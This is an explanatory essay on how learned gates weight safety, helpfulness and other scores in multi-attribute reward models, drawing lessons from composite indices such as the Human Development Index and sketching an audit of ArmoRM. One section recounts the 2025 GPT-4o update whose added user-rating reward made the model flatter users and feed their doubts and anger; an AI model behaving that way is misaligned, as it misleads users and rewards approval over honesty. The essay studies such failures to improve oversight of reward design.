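If the error varies as much as the quality, the weight falls by half. The gate's loss is different, but the effect should be similar. A low weight on safety could therefore mean that the people who chose between the answers cared little about safety, or that they cared a lot and the safety head was poor at detecting what they cared about. These cases need different remedies, but you can't tell them apart from the weight alone.

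*ENCORE* also objects that the gate's nonlinear layers obscure how important each rule is. This is true of the overall pattern but not of a single decision, since the weights on any one prompt are plain numbers. But nobody can read a general statement such as "safety outweighs style whenever the request involves chemicals" off the three hidden layers.

### What each side can reply

A defender of the gate can say that the objection about data applies just as much to a single-score model and to fixed weights found by search. The gate at least turns the effect of the data into a number that people can dispute. It is also quick to retrain, so a developer who dislikes the weights can try another mix of data. And it is unclear who could state and defend the right weights for every possible prompt, so a million comparisons may be a better guide than one engineer's guess.

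Critics can reasonably answer that a fixed weight commits the developer on every prompt, while a gate's output only shows the weight used on one. If someone complains about the weight of 0.05 on the mould question, the developer can always reply that the prompt was unusual. To call 0.05 too low, the critic also needs a standard for what would be acceptable, and a developer who had such a standard could write it down as a rule.

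As a compromise, a developer can combine a written rule with a gate. Suppose the rule gives safety a weight of at least 0.2 and the gate divides the rest. On the mould question, the dangerous answer then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the safe one scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.84. On a mathematics problem where both answers are equally safe, the minimum doesn't change which answer scores higher, because safety adds nothing to the margin and the other weights all shrink in the same proportion. The drawback is that errors in the safety head affect scores more on ordinary prompts, where it has had the least training.

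The critics seem right that a learned gate provides no reasons for its weights. But it lets an outsider see a trade-off between attributes that a single score hides, even if nobody will defend it. Whether that trade-off means much depends on the attribute scores being weighted.

### Different weights, nearly the same ranking

Suppose two scores X and Y each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. One developer publishes weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another publishes 0.2 and 0.8. The first appears to value X four times as much as Y, and the second the reverse. Their totals are

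$$T_1 = 0.8X + 0.2Y, \qquad T_2 = 0.2X + 0.8Y$$

Both have the same variance, and their covariance follows by multiplying out:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T_1) = 0.64 + 0.04 + 2(0.16)\rho = 0.68 + 0.32\rho$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(T_1,T_2) = 0.16 + 0.16 + (0.64 + 0.04)\rho = 0.32 + 0.68\rho$$

$$\operatorname{Corr}(T_1,T_2) = \frac{0.32 + 0.68\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\rho}$$

In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found a correlation of 0.943 between the ratings for helpfulness and correctness. Putting that into the formula gives 0.961/0.982, or about 0.98. The two developers' reward models therefore rank answers almost identically, even though the developers have published opposite priorities.

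If the scores are normally distributed, two totals with correlation r rank a share arccos(r)/π of answer pairs in opposite orders. The table applies this formula to helpfulness paired with other attributes. The first three rows use correlations from HelpSteer2, and the last uses an invented attribute that conflicts with helpfulness, as safety might on dangerous requests.

| Second attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs that change order |
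|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.98 | 7% |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.52 | 33% |
| Conflicting attribute | −0.5 | −0.04 | 51% |

Weights therefore reveal the most about priorities when attributes conflict. A published weight on safety relative to helpfulness can reveal a lot if the scores come from prompts where the two conflict, whereas one on correctness relative to helpfulness reveals very little.

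Even the 7% can matter, because those pairs aren't a random sample. The two totals differ by 0.6(X − Y), so the order changes only when helpfulness and correctness disagree. A persuasive but wrong answer that is one standard deviation more helpful than its rival and one standard deviation less correct wins by 0.6 under the first set of weights and loses by 0.6 under the second. In data like HelpSteer2, a gap that large would be more than four standard deviations from the average, so an auditor could read thousands of pairs without finding one. But a policy in training can learn to write many such answers if they earn a high reward. The choice of weights could therefore matter for the trained policy even if it hardly affects the ranking of existing answers.

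### Published weights in public policy

Governments and international bodies have for decades published composite indices, weighted sums that reduce, for example, a country's health, schooling and income to one number. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) asked whether the published weights match each component's real influence. They measured influence as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one component were held fixed. When the relationship between the component and the index is linear, this share is their squared correlation.

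Their opening example is a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. She standardizes all three scores, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications are uncorrelated with either. The squared correlations with the total are 0.66 for both teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, even though the formula treats them equally. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) describes the same effect as unknown implicit weights that come from the correlations rather than from the people who built the index.

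This applies to a reward model with several overlapping heads. Suppose a gate gives a weight of 0.25 to safety and to each of three overall quality scores. The quality scores correlate at 0.9 with one another and are uncorrelated with safety. If all four scores are standardized, the squared correlation with the total is 0.83 for each quality score and 0.11 for safety. An outsider who reads "25% safety" would overestimate safety's influence by more than a factor of two.

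The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index was an even clearer case. Its 2009 edition gave school enrolment a weight of 11%, adult literacy 22%, and life expectancy and income 33% each. Paruolo and colleagues found that each of the four accounted for between 78% and 84% of the variance in the index, because rich countries also tend to be healthy and literate. They call such weights "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index had the opposite problem. It gave two components the same weight, but fixing one would have removed about two-thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth, because several components were negatively correlated.

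Changing the weights can't always give each component its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues tried this on five indices, and for four of them no set of positive weights would have worked. ArmoRM's gate can output only positive weights, so it may face the same limit.

Publishing the formula did let outsiders find these problems. The developers of the Sustainable Society Index discussed the results with Paruolo and colleagues, who report that the next edition was considerably better. Publication also let people argue publicly about values. In 2010 the HDI switched from averaging its components to multiplying them and taking the cube root, so that a high score on one could no longer fully make up for a low score on another. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) used the new formula to calculate that the extra income per person needed to make up for losing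 one year of life expectancy was 51 cents in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's HDI.

The low figure results from the multiplication. When a country's income score is close to zero, a tiny gain raises both that score and the whole product by the same large proportion. The change was meant to stop income from compensating for poor health, but it lowered the index's valuation of a longer life in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, notes that the reports had never discussed these trade-offs, and adds in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that most users would probably not notice the change. A developer who replaces a weighted sum of attribute scores with a product, to stop helpfulness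 from making up for poor safety, could produce equally strange trade-offs.

Francisco Rodriguez defended the Human Development Index (HDI) and, according to Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), called it incorrect even to calculate such trade-offs. Ravallion replied that the trade-off is just the ratio of two weights, and that anyone assessing an index needs to know it. He also proposed a different formula, which *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* later found gave more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings. Gabbuti and Vecchi argue that every version of the formula represents its author's ethical system.

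So publishing the weights didn't produce agreement, and it may never do so. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development avoids the choice in its Better Life Index by letting users set and share their own weights. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) observes that no set of weights has priority over another unless people agree on the reasons for it, which it considers unlikely when an index judges governments. But critics of the HDI could say exactly what they objected to and calculate how much it mattered.

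Paruolo and colleagues quote a 2009 report in which Joseph Stiglitz and others praise composite indices for stating their weights openly but complain that "their normative implications are seldom made explicit or justified". The same complaint applies to a learned gate, which is harder to argue about than the HDI for two reasons. First, the HDI has one formula, so Ravallion could calculate its trade-offs for every country from public data, whereas the gate's trade-offs differ for every prompt. Second, people chose the HDI's formula and someone defended it, whereas a developer whose gate learned a weight of 0.05 can truthfully say that nobody chose that weight.

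### What have developers disclosed?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals and that the signals and "their relative weighting" shape the result, but it doesn't give the weights. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave.

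The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This can happen even if the main signal's weight stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a plain answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and the new signal scores the flattering answer 0.50 higher. If the new signal has a weight of 0.5, it adds 0.25 in the flattering answer's favour, and that answer wins by 0.05. An outsider who could see only the main signal's weight would notice no change.

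The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, so the written policy and the combined reward conflicted. OpenAI didn't catch this before release. Its standard evaluations and its trial with a small group of users looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The case suggests that comparing weights with a policy is difficult even for people with access to both. It also shows why a list of signals is weak disclosure, since the list would have looked reasonable before and after the update.

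Research releases have been more specific. NVIDIA's model cards give numerical weights, Gunjal and colleagues published the four weights they used for rubrics in 2025, and *ENCORE* gives the formula for its weights. Other researchers can use this information, but users of a commercial chatbot can't learn from it how the developer weighted safety against helpfulness.

### An audit that could be run

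The ArmoRM model, its code and its training datasets are public, so outsiders could audit the gate without the developers' help. Parts of such an audit already exist, and the plan below combines them with tests that follow from the problems above.

For a few thousand prompts, the auditor would log both answers' scores, the effective weights and each attribute's contribution. The most useful summary is how often the losing answer would have won without safety's contribution. Verma recommends a similar log for training runs, with the full record of each attempt, the score for every component of the reward, and flags for particular behaviors. In his example, the combined reward is a single number, "0.42", but a reader of the log can see that the agent's mistakes were unsupported guesses about obscure subjects. He adds that people can use an old log to answer new questions without more computation.

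An auditor could test pairs of responses that differ in one attribute, such as a cleaning guide with and without the advice to mix bleach and vinegar. The safe version should score higher, and much of its lead should come from the safety head. If nearly all of the lead comes from the correctness head, the ranking is right for now, but raising the weight on safety won't give the protection a developer would expect. Nadaf's software can return the directions of all 19 heads separately, so an auditor could also look inside the network for the parts that affect the safety score. Listing each part's contribution takes about ten seconds per pair, but testing what each part causes takes about half an hour, so an auditor would have to choose pairs for that test carefully.

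The auditor would swap the weights, scoring answers to dangerous prompts with the weights that the gate gives to mathematics problems, then with its average weights over all prompts, and count how many rankings change. If few do, the weights matter as little as those in the 2009 HDI. Small changes in the weights may alter rankings, because ArmoRM's margins are narrow. On Nadaf's correctness pairs, the scores of the better and worse answers differed by only 0.02 on average, although that figure averages the heads instead of using the gate. Moving 0.1 of the weight between two heads whose margins differ by 0.2 could cancel a lead of that size.

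HH-RLHF and a dedicated safety dataset make up about 19% of the gate's training pairs. To test whether this mix sets the trade-off between safety and quality, the auditor would retrain the gate without those datasets, then with twice as much of them, and measure the trade-off on the same prompts each time. Weight can shift arbitrarily between near-duplicate heads, so the auditor would also retrain the gate several times on the original mix with different random starting points, and preferably treat all the quality heads as one group when calculating the trade-off. If doubling the safety data changes the trade-off far more than a new starting point does, the mix does set it. If doubling the data hardly changes it, the critics' main argument is weaker than it looks, and the auditor should examine the heads and the backbone next.

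**Compare the weights with a written priority order.** Someone should write this before seeing any results, so that they can't adjust it to fit. Suppose the rule is that, on requests that could lead to injury, no improvement elsewhere may make up for a drop of d or more in safety. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to one, the other attributes together can add at most 1 − g_s to an answer's total. The rule therefore holds for certain only if

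$$g_s\, d > 1 - g_s \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_s > \frac{1}{1+d}$$

For a drop of 0.5, safety needs a weight above 0.67. The auditor could report the share of dangerous prompts on which the gate passes this test, after adjusting for the verbosity penalty. The test is strict because it allows for every other score rising from 0 to 1 while safety falls, which would be rare in existing answers. A developer might reasonably adopt a weaker rule, but would then have to say how much improvement in the other scores justifies a given drop in safety.

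All of this requires access to the model. Nadaf notes that tools like his can't be used on the reward models inside leading companies' training pipelines. Only the developer, or someone it gives access, could run the audit on those models.
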